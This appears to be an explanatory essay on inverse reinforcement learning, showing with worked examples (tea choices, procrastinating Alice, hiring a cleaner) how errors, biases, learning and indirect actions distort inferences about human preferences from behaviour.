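# Inferring human preferences from behaviour that does not directly maximise reward

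## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and what is assumed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what a person wants by watching what they do. The person being watched is called the demonstrator, and the person or machine drawing the conclusions is called the observer. Engineers use IRL when they want a machine to do something useful but cannot write down in numbers what counts as doing it well. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem under other names. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that both assume people choose so as to maximise an expected reward, which lets an analyst reason backwards from choices to rewards. The largest published application they know of is from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route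 preferences to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

But the premise is false as a general statement about people. Ho and Griffiths (2021) say so in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, citing violations of rational choice that psychologists have documented since the 1970s. People make mistakes. They also sometimes pay others to get them what they want, or do a task in an odd way to teach someone who is watching. An observer who treats every action as a direct attempt to get reward can misread people's preferences in all of these cases, in different ways.

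### Rewards, policies and the value of an action

Researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made over time. It has a set of states (the ways the world can be) and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns each state or action a number for how good it is for the demonstrator, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

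Immediate rewards do not explain much of what people do, because most actions are steps towards something else, as when someone fills a kettle to make tea. Predicting a choice therefore requires the value of the action, written Q(s, a). This is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards if they then act as well as possible. Suppose that filling the kettle has an immediate reward of −0.2 because of the effort, that the tea which follows is worth 1, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. Filling the kettle then has a value of −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7. If the alternative is a glass of tap water worth 0.3 straight away, a person who chooses perfectly fills the kettle, even though the immediate reward for doing so is negative.

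Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the reverse problem, which Ramachandran and Amir restate in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

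Saying that someone "is optimising" a reward function assumes that their behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell made this assumption explicit in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

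An observer who knows a person's reward function can make a new plan when the surroundings change, whereas copied behaviour is then not much help. How accurate the inferred reward needs to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for imitation, a wrong reward function does no harm if it helps the observer copy the behaviour. To find out what the person wants, though, the observer needs an inferred reward that matches the real one as closely as possible, which is much harder to achieve.

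### Putting probabilities on reward functions

With so many reward functions in contention, Ramachandran and Amir proposed to keep them all and give each a probability. The observer starts with a prior P(R), a degree of belief in each candidate reward function before seeing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(actions | R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two factors for every candidate and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The prior can include background knowledge, such as that most states have no particular reward and a few are goals. The other factor, the likelihood, is the probability that a person with reward function R would have done what this person did. If the person's policy stays the same throughout, the likelihood of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions.

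So the observer needs a number for how likely a person who wants tea is to make tea, and the reward function on its own does not supply one. The usual source is the Boltzmann-rational model, under which people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. Better actions are likelier, every action has some chance, and cheap mistakes are commoner than expensive ones. The number β sets how strongly value governs choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best action. In the kettle case, where the two options differ by 0.4, the person fills the kettle about 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 5. (Notation varies. Some papers write α for β, and others use its inverse.)

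*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits the Boltzmann rule to Luce in 1959 and to Ziebart and colleagues half a century later. Early IRL research assumed flawless demonstrators. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that several groups then adopted the Boltzmann form at about the same time, for different reasons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. There too, β is normally a constant fixed in advance.

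### One cup of tea

The value of this constant, β, can greatly change what an observer infers from the same choice. Suppose an observer considers only two hypotheses, that a colleague prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit or coffee to tea by 1 unit, and thinks them equally likely. The colleague makes tea. The Boltzmann formula gives this choice a probability of e^β / (e^β + 1) if she prefers tea and 1 / (e^β + 1) if she prefers coffee. Because the priors are equal and these two probabilities add up to 1, the observer's new belief that she prefers tea is also e^β / (e^β + 1). That is 73% if the observer assumes β = 1, and 99.3% if the observer assumes she chooses more reliably, with β = 5.

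Every further tea multiplies the odds by e^β, and every coffee divides them by the same amount.

| Assumed β | Belief in the tea hypothesis after one tea | After three teas and one coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% |

Assuming a high β is risky when people make mistakes. Suppose she prefers tea but absent-mindedly makes coffee on the one morning when the observer is there. An observer who assumes β = 1 then puts the probability that she prefers tea at 27%, and one who assumes β = 5 puts it at 0.7%. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that once a person has made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes a suboptimal choice, the true reward function stays among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. Ghosal and colleagues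 advise guessing low when in doubt, which seems right because overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it.

The observer can estimate β from the choices themselves if she knows how strong the person's preference is. If the person prefers tea by 1 unit, as in the example, the probability of three teas followed by a coffee is about 10.5% at β = 1 and about 0.7% at β = 5, so these choices favour β = 1. If the strength of the preference is unknown, the observer cannot separate it from β, because multiplying every reward by five multiplies every Q by five, and β enters the formula only as a multiplier of Q. A person with β = 5 and a preference of 1 unit therefore behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and a preference of 5 units. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a learner's error about the expert's level of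 randomness amounts to rescaling the expert's reward. Ghosal and colleagues get round the problem by calibration, giving the person a known reward function to pursue and measuring how noisily the person pursues it.

Researchers also interpret the randomness in different ways. Ramachandran and Amir treat their version of β as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The econometricians whom Rawat and Rust survey assume instead that the person always picks the best option, but that the analyst cannot see everything that affects the choice, such as whether the colleague slept badly or the milk was off. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the result is exactly the same formula. An action that looks like an error may therefore be a sensible response to something the observer missed, and the observer cannot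 use the formula to tell which it is.

### Why the observer needs a human model

The Boltzmann formula is an example of a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. Ho and Griffiths call this a forward model because it runs from wants to actions. An observer has to run such a model in reverse to infer wants from actions. If a colleague picked the drink she likes less 73% of the time, her choosing tea would be evidence that she prefers coffee. Treating her choice as evidence that she prefers tea therefore relies on the assumption that people tend to choose what they like.

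People seem to infer each other's goals in a similar way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed participants animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked what the figures were heading for. A model that inverts a Boltzmann-style planner predicted the participants' answers well. Baker and colleagues describe the inverse problem as ill-posed, meaning that the evidence does not determine the answer without strong prior knowledge about how minds work.

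That prior knowledge can be wrong. A human model is misspecified when the true relation between reward and behaviour is not among those the model allows. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty, because an observer who is unsure whether β is 1 or 5 can include both values and use the evidence to weigh them, whereas no setting of a misspecified model is correct. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer whose model assumes that everyone is fully informed will conclude that the person knew it was closed and wanted a walk, not a drink.

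More data does not necessarily help either. Suppose the office coffee machine has been broken for ten days and the observer does not know it. The colleague makes tea ten times. At β = 1, the odds in favour of the tea hypothesis are now e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, even though she would have chosen coffee every time if she could.

Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever eliminate misspecification outside very narrow domains, because doing so would require a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They examine the three human models that most IRL algorithms use: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy, which is related to Boltzmann rationality but adds a reward for varied behaviour. These models tolerate some kinds of error, but even a mild mistake about the person's discount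 factor, or about how actions change the world, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) also showed that wrongly assuming a person was Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than the kind of irrationality did when the observer knew which kind it was.

### Acting as if nobody were learning

The standard human models also assume that the person acts in isolation, as if the robot learning from them did not exist. This assumption is easy to miss because no symbol in the formulas represents it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the term "demonstration by expert" for the assumption that the person acts optimally in isolation. They count the Boltzmann model as a variation on it, since a noisy expert still behaves as though alone. In the kettle example, Q includes the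 effort of filling the kettle and the tea at the end, but nothing for what an onlooker might learn.

It is often harmless to assume that a person isn't acting for an observer's benefit. A driver whose phone happens to log the trip, for example, is not driving for the benefit of the log. The assumption fails when the person knows that somebody is trying to learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that making a cup of coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to get coffee, and that a good teacher would also explain the steps and show where the backup supplies are. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook teaching a complete novice to cook a chicken. The cook makes sure the novice sees them wash thoroughly after touching the raw meat, so that the novice learns to keep it away from other food. An observer who assumes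 that the cook is simply making dinner would see some of that washing as wasted effort.

### Error, indirect action and communicative action

If a person wants a clean kitchen, the direct action is to clean it herself, without considering who might be watching. In the standard models, she does this well, apart from some random error.

She may clean it badly, missing the grease behind the cooker or using a product that leaves streaks. These are errors, and an observer who assumes she is a competent cleaner will conclude that she does not mind grease.

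She may instead hire a cleaner. Somebody who watches only what she does with her own hands will see a weekly payment but no interest in clean kitchens. Hiring the cleaner is an indirect action, one that serves a preference through another person, a device, a standing routine or the person's own later self. The formalism can in principle represent such actions. Baker and colleagues, describing a head chef's job as a Markov decision process, list delegating tasks to the kitchen staff among the chef's actions. But the observer has to include delegation among the possible actions and know what it leads to.

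Or she may clean slowly so that a helper can learn. Suppose the job takes her 20 minutes at full speed and 40 minutes as a lesson, and the helper then does the next ten cleanings. She has spent 20 extra minutes to save 200. An observer who assumes demonstration by expert will conclude that she enjoys scrubbing or doesn't value her time. Cleaning slowly for this reason is a communicative action, meaning one chosen at least partly for what it will lead an observer to believe.

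Only the bad cleaning is a failure to pursue the preference well. Hiring help and teaching a helper are good ways of getting a clean kitchen, possibly better than doing the job quickly herself. Lowering β to account for them would therefore be a mistake, because it makes the observer treat her behaviour as less informative, when paying for a cleaner every week is rather strong evidence of what she wants. The line between indirect and communicative action is less sharp, since teaching a helper also gets the kitchen cleaned through somebody else. But the slow demonstration works by changing what the helper believes, while paying a cleaner works whether or not the cleaner forms a view about her preferences.

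## Mistakes as evidence: noise, bias, false belief and learning

Someone who cleans a kitchen badly may miss a different spot each time. The Boltzmann-rational model describes this kind of random error reasonably well. It does not cover systematic errors, such as missing the same patch every week because she never looks there.

The difference matters more as data accumulate. Suppose a woman prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop by 1 unit, and an observer who assumes β = 1 considers only this preference and its reverse. If she errs at random at the rate β = 1 implies, she eats at the café on about 73 days in 100, and the observer soon infers her preference correctly. But if her route takes her past the doughnut shop on 60 days in 100 and she gives in every time, an observer who updates as in the tea and coffee example will favour the wrong answer by e^2, or about 7 to 1, after ten lunches.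 After 100 lunches the odds are e^20, or about 485 million to 1. Assuming a lower β slows this down but doesn't reverse it, because at any β above zero the observer treats the more common choice as the preferred one.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer could accurately predict when this person will next smoke and still be wrong about what they value. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that an observer has found the right reward function.

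### Alice puts off her paper

Researchers have closely studied a systematic error called hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to the near future. In the standard model, a reward that arrives after d days counts for γ^d of its full value. Under hyperbolic discounting it counts for 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly the person discounts. This curve drops steeply at first and then flattens.

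Evans and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a choice between $100 on one day and $110 on the next. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that exponential discounting cannot produce such reversals, because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them. With γ = 0.9, for example, a person takes the $100 in both cases.

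Steinhardt and Evans show how this affects an observer. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work takes 1 unit of effort and later brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows how much effort the work takes and wants to infer R. Alice waits until the ninth day to do it.

Steinhardt and Evans compare two observers. One assumes that Alice plans optimally, apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she has waited six days, this observer is very confident that R is less than 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. The other observer also considers that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, and never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper.

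A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, since doing it later is only worse. If she doesn't care about the task and rarely errs, she will almost certainly wait all six days. If she picks at random each day, the probability that she waits all six days is 1 in 64. The noise-only observer therefore finds the first explanation far better and wrongly concludes that she doesn't care.

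Then she does the work on day nine, and the explanation no longer fits. An accurate chooser would have done the work on day one if she cared about it, and not at all if she didn't. The best remaining explanation is that Alice chooses more or less at random. Random choice gives her exact sequence of choices a probability of only 1 in 512, but that probability is the same whatever the paper is worth to her. Her actions are therefore no longer evidence for or against any value of R, and the observer's estimate returns to about where it was before day one.

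An observer using a discounting model can infer much more from the same nine days. Suppose that k = 1, that the reward arrives the day after the work, and that R is 2.6. (The tiny cost of delay and any random noise can be ignored here.) Seen from today, working today is worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37, so she puts it off, and the next morning she faces the same choice. On day nine she can no longer put it off, so she does the work, because 0.30 is better than nothing. With k = 1, this pattern arises only if R is between 2 and 3. Below 2 she would never do the work, and above 3 she would start at once. Her procrastination would therefore let an observer who knew how she discounts put quite narrow limits on what the paper is worth to her.

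### Giving in, going round, and not knowing

This Alice doesn't foresee that she will put the work off again. Evans and colleagues call such a person Naive. A Sophisticated person discounts in the same way but predicts her own future choices correctly. With the numbers above, a Sophisticated Alice would finish on day three, because she knows she would otherwise wait until day six.

Evans and colleagues built both types into a model and tested it on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. A Naive walker sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A Sophisticated walker with similar preferences takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts, as a simple commitment device. Each restaurant has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so the model can represent food that is tempting up close but regretted later.

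The observer in this model jointly infers how much the walker values each restaurant, what she believes about which ones are open, whether and how strongly she discounts, whether she is Naive or Sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. From the Naive route, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not much more, since she gave in.

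False beliefs can also explain behaviour. If the noodle shop is closed, someone who takes the long detour to the café may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. As with the closed café in the previous section, an observer who assumes full knowledge cannot consider this explanation. Steinhardt and Evans add the case of a person who keeps forgetting their passwords, where an observer might infer that the person wants to reset them.

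In one test, the same walker made three trips and ate doughnuts on two of them. A model without time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café.

Evans and colleagues then compared the model with people in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people saw either the Naive or the Sophisticated route, after two earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest ratings went to giving in to temptation for the Naive route and to avoiding temptation for the Sophisticated one.
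- In the second, people had no information about earlier trips or about what the walker knew, and wrote their own explanations (31 people for the Naive route and 40 for the Sophisticated one). They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because it explains these routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.
- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% of them concluded that the walker preferred the café.

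The third result has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it does not show that most people would favour the café. It is still evidence against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. A more serious limitation is that the walker was invented, so the experiments compare the model with human judgement rather than with anyone's real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

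### Wrong ideas about how the controls work

People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. Someone who underestimates how fast a car picks up speed will brake late, and an observer who assumes she understands the car may conclude that she enjoys hard braking. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treated such behaviour as nearly optimal under the person's own beliefs about how the world works, which the observer must then infer.

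Their method began with tasks whose rewards the observer already knew. If the observer knows where the driver is trying to go, her odd steering is evidence about how she thinks the steering works. The observer could then use these estimated beliefs to infer her rewards in new tasks. The method needed several training tasks with different targets, because with only one, the observer could explain anything she did by assuming she believed every action led straight to the target.

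In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of a demonstrator with wrong beliefs about movement. When given an estimate of those beliefs, it recovered the rewards accurately. An algorithm that tried to learn the rewards and beliefs together beat a random policy but did much worse than the method that estimated the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The researchers used their play to estimate a version of the game's physics under which the same key presses would have made more sense. This version ran more slowly than the real game. A program then used the estimate to work out where the player expected each key press to take the craft, and fired whatever thruster would take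 it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were close to the players' real ones, though it is indirect because nobody can directly observe what a player believes about gravity. Only the simulation, not the human study, tested whether the method recovers unknown rewards.

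### Things people do not notice

A driver who skids on ice may know perfectly well what ice does and simply not have noticed any. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. The probability that she uses a picture C is

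P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is how well she would really do if she planned as though only the objects in C existed. |C| is the number of objects in C, which matters because each takes some effort to keep in mind. H(C) is a bias from habit, with weights for noticing or ignoring particular kinds of object. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a positive weight for ice, and someone from southern California a negative one.

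Banerjee and colleagues first tried this on a small simulated road with two patches of ice. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and hitting a traffic cone loses 10. Driving on ice has no penalty, but a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. The best policy avoids both patches. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first patch but not the second, which is near the parked cars, and a driver with a strong bias drives over both.

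Banerjee and colleagues tested whether an observer using standard IRL could explain this as a liking for ice. They generated 100 drives from a biased driver on another road and gave the observer the true rewards. It could add a bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and adjust the noise level and the discount factor. Even the best fit was poor. The fitted driver was noisier and sometimes never reached the goal. It also mostly crossed just the first of two ice patches, while the biased driver had crossed both about equally often. So in this case, an observer with a wrong model of the human could find out that something was wrong by checking the fit. That is encouraging, but the doughnut example shows that it will not always happen.

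The researchers then used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real driving. They simulated 215 drivers with different attention biases and generated 80 drives for each, totalling 12 minutes. From these drives they could recover the biases reliably. The human recordings supplied only the movements of the surrounding cars, so the researchers did not estimate any human driver's biases.

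This is half of what an observer needs to learn preferences, because Banerjee and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the driver's rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did in their first step. Fixing the reward to measure the error is a sensible start, but outside a game or a simulator it's often unclear how anyone would know the reward in advance. Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference of rewards and biases, and tests on human drivers, to future work.

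### Short plans, wrong goals and slips

A person with the right beliefs can still fail to think far enough ahead, as when she leaves the house without her keys. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) distinguished three kinds of mistake. The person may briefly pursue a garbled version of her goal, such as a misspelt word. Her plan may be too short, because she searches only a limited number of steps ahead before acting and then planning again. Or she may have a good plan and slip while carrying it out. An observer using the Boltzmann model can account only for the slips, because the model assumes the person has worked out the value of every option.

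In the first experiment, people watched a figure in a maze trying to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one case the figure wanted the red gem but used a key on the first door without collecting the two other keys it needed, so it got stuck at the second door. The human observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. The Boltzmann observer could not account for someone heading for a dead end, so at that moment its estimate shifted away from the red gem and towards the yellow one, the only gem the figure could still reach.

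In the second experiment, the figure stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it meant to spell "pear" and built "paer", people still guessed "pear". The Boltzmann observer rated "reap" as more likely, because "reap" can be reached from "paer" in fewer moves.

Across all cases, the full model's inferences correlated with those of human observers at 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 with the blocks (27 people), higher than for any simpler model. The advantage depended on the type of mistake. For slips in the maze, the Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full one. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the figure needed to undo only one or two moves, which random error can explain. The Boltzmann model seems adequate for small mistakes that people soon correct, but seems to fail when a mistake affects a whole plan.

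More recent work has applied models of short-range planning to real people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the planning depth vary from moment to moment, since people look less far ahead when they are pressed for time. They trained several planners that shared one reward function but looked different distances ahead, then fitted a rule for how much weight each planner gets in each situation. Their data came from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

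On street layouts not used in training, the method correctly predicted 64.7% of people's actions, against 54.9% for a standard IRL method that assumes unlimited foresight. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The reward function that Kim and colleagues recovered was consistent with the one from the standard method, so in these two tasks a better account of planning improved predictions of people's actions without much changing the conclusion about what they wanted.

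### When a mistake reveals more than a good choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan claim in *Human irrationality* that an observer who models a person's bias correctly can sometimes learn more from that person than from someone who chooses perfectly. This goes further than the discussion so far, which has treated mistakes as an obstacle that a good human model can remove.

Suppose a man prefers tea to water, and an observer wants to know whether the difference in reward is 0.5, 1 or 2 units, with each equally likely. If he always makes the best choice, he drinks tea every day in all three cases, so watching him for a hundred days doesn't help the observer distinguish them. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, he drinks tea on about 62%, 73% or 88% of days, respectively. After 73 days of tea and 27 of water, the observer can assign a 93% probability to a difference of 1 unit. Choosing water is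 a mistake, and how often he makes it shows how strongly he prefers tea. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove a general version of this result, in which a Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal the reward completely, whereas a perfect chooser's reveal nothing about it.

The observer in this example must know that β is 1 to separate the strength of the preference from the noise.

Systematic errors can help in the same way. Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible reward functions, each giving a different weight to speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she behaved much the same under all four. When she planned only three or five steps ahead and cared enough about speed, she went off the road to overtake the car in front, and this mistake showed that she valued speed highly.

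| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability on the true reward | Similarity to the true reward, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 |

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward, averaged over cases, so lower is better. The third column converts the log loss back into a probability. With four candidates the observer starts at 25%, so it learned essentially nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver. The last column comes from a different inference method, and a value of 1 means the estimated reward points in exactly the right direction.

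The researchers also tested other biases in 20 small random environments, including overconfidence about controlling random events, optimism, pessimism, several kinds of short-sightedness, and a "prospect" bias that treats gains and losses differently. For every type except the prospect bias, at least one strength of the bias was more informative than perfect rationality. This result is limited because it compares only the best setting of each bias with the rational case. Many other settings made inference worse, and a real person's bias may not be at the most informative strength.

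The benefit also disappears if the observer has the wrong model. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't seen the large one further off, and an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the two are worth about the same to her. Such errors could leave the observer worse off than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. But an observer that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or the wrong form of short-sightedness, often still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

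Chan, Critch and Dragan argue that learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational, and that seems right. But they chose the bias in their simulations. Real people have a mixture of biases, and attempts to learn an unknown bias from behaviour have serious problems.

### People who are still finding out what they like

All of these models assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same. Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may watch a western, two comedies and a documentary before she discovers that she likes thrillers. Her early choices are a poor guide to her tastes, though they are not errors in the usual sense, since trying things is a good way to find out what she likes.

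Mistakes people make while learning can be informative if the observer takes the learning into account. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. Button A delivers an apple and button B delivers a banana, except that with probability ε the machine swaps them. At ε = 0.5, each button is equally likely to deliver either fruit. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers.

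A learner who doesn't know the machine reacts to the fruit she gets. Suppose that the fruit she likes is worth 1 and the other −1, that β is 1, and that she starts with an estimate of 0 for both buttons. She presses A and gets a banana. If she likes bananas, she values A at 1 and presses it again with probability 73%. If she doesn't, she values it at −1, and the probability is 27%. So if she presses A again, an observer who started at even odds should put the probability that she likes bananas at 73%. This doesn't depend on ε. When the buttons are reliable, though, someone who knows the machine reveals more than the learner does. At ε = 0, two presses of A by such a person would put the probability that she likes apples at 98%.

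Giles and Chan found a similar pattern, also entirely in simulation, using a grid world with 25 possible reward functions. Learners revealed more than experienced demonstrators when choices were noisy (β = 2) and less when choices were accurate (β = 10). After 181 attempts at the task, an observer who wrongly assumed that a learner's policy was fixed gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. Inference was worst for the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people try a task before collecting data from them. An observer who knew that the demonstrator was learning, but had a parameter of the learning process wrong, usually did much better.

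*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies what an observer can guarantee in such cases. The learner sees her rewards, but the observer sees only her actions. The possible guarantees depend on how much the observer assumes about how she learns.

The weaker assumption is that she has "no regret". Regret is the total reward she would have got by always choosing the best action, minus the total she actually got. A no-regret learner may do badly at first, but her average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best for her by guessing that it is whatever she did last. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a single repeated choice, the total reward lost through the observer's wrong guesses is at most 1 more than her own regret.

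But the observer is only guaranteed to learn the best action. A learner who picks the same film genre every time would have no regret if she loved it and found everything else worthless, or if she liked all genres equally. The observer can't distinguish these cases, however long they watch her. This matters if the service drops that genre, because the observer won't know what she would like instead.

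The stronger assumption is that she chooses Boltzmann-rationally, using estimates of the rewards that get closer to the truth over time. Her occasional choices of the lesser options then show how much she values them, like the glasses of water in the tea example. The observer can count how often she has chosen each option and use the Boltzmann formula to infer the differences in reward. If β is 1 and she has watched thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the estimated difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit. Her early experiments distort the counts, but they make up a shrinking share of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

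The guarantee holds only if the observer knows β and the learner has tried every option, and the bound becomes very loose when she rarely chooses one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the Boltzmann assumption is unrealistic about human limitations, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action exactly.

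## Acting indirectly: delegation, routines, commitments and long plans

Nobody calculates the exact value of every action, because doing so would leave little time to act. People eat at their usual restaurant to avoid having to decide, and they pay others to do what others do better. They restrict their own future choices when they expect their resolve to weaken. They also put up with years of dull work to reach a goal at the end of it.

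People who act in these indirect ways are usually choosing well in a larger problem than the one the observer has written down, even though they can seem to be choosing badly. The observer's Markov decision process may have no action for hiring somebody, leave out the effort of thinking, or stop before the reward arrives.

### Hiring a cleaner

Suppose that a clean house is worth V to a woman. Cleaning it herself costs her 60 in time and effort and always works. A cleaner costs 40, and she thinks the cleaner will do the job properly with probability 0.9. She then has three options:

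- leave the house dirty, worth 0
- clean it herself, worth V − 60
- hire the cleaner, worth 0.9V − 40

An observer whose model has only the first two options sees that she does not clean and concludes that V is below 60. If V is 150, this is badly wrong. Cleaning would be worth 90 to her, but she doesn't do it because hiring is worth 95.

An observer who includes hiring gets a different answer. The person prefers hiring to a dirty house only if 0.9V is more than 40, so V must be above 44.4. She prefers hiring to cleaning only if 0.9V − 40 is more than V − 60, so V must be below 200. Above that limit, she would rather clean the house herself because the one-in-ten chance of a bad job outweighs the 20 she saves by hiring. If she values a clean house at 300, for example, she loses 30 on average from that chance.

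Adding the cleaner to the model also changes what the observer should conclude about people who do their own cleaning. Their choice now shows that V is above 200, not just above 60.

These limits depend on how much she trusts the cleaner. If she thinks the cleaner will succeed with probability p, she hires when V is between 40/p and 20/(1 − p).

| Her belief that the cleaner will succeed | Values of V at which she hires |
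|---|---|
| 0.60 | none |
| 0.70 | 57.1 to 66.7 |
| 0.80 | 50 to 100 |
| 0.90 | 44.4 to 200 |
| 0.95 | 42.1 to 400 |

At p = 2/3 both limits equal 60. When p is lower, she never hires, whatever V is. If V is under 60, the expected benefit of hiring is less than the 40 she would pay. If V is 60 or more, the expected loss from a bad job is more than the 20 she would save. So if she hires at these prices, she must think the cleaner has at least a two in three chance of succeeding, and the observer learns something about her trust in the cleaner as well as how much she values clean floors.

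It is harder to separate the two. Suppose the cleaner's price goes up gradually, and at 50 she stops hiring and picks up the mop. This tells the observer that (1 − p)V is 10. She could value a clean house at 100 and trust the cleaner 90% of the time, or value it at 200 and trust the cleaner 95% of the time. Checking how often the cleaner really succeeds would help only if she knows it too, because she acts on her own estimate. (She would reveal more by telling the cleaner which rooms matter most, but that is a communicative action.)

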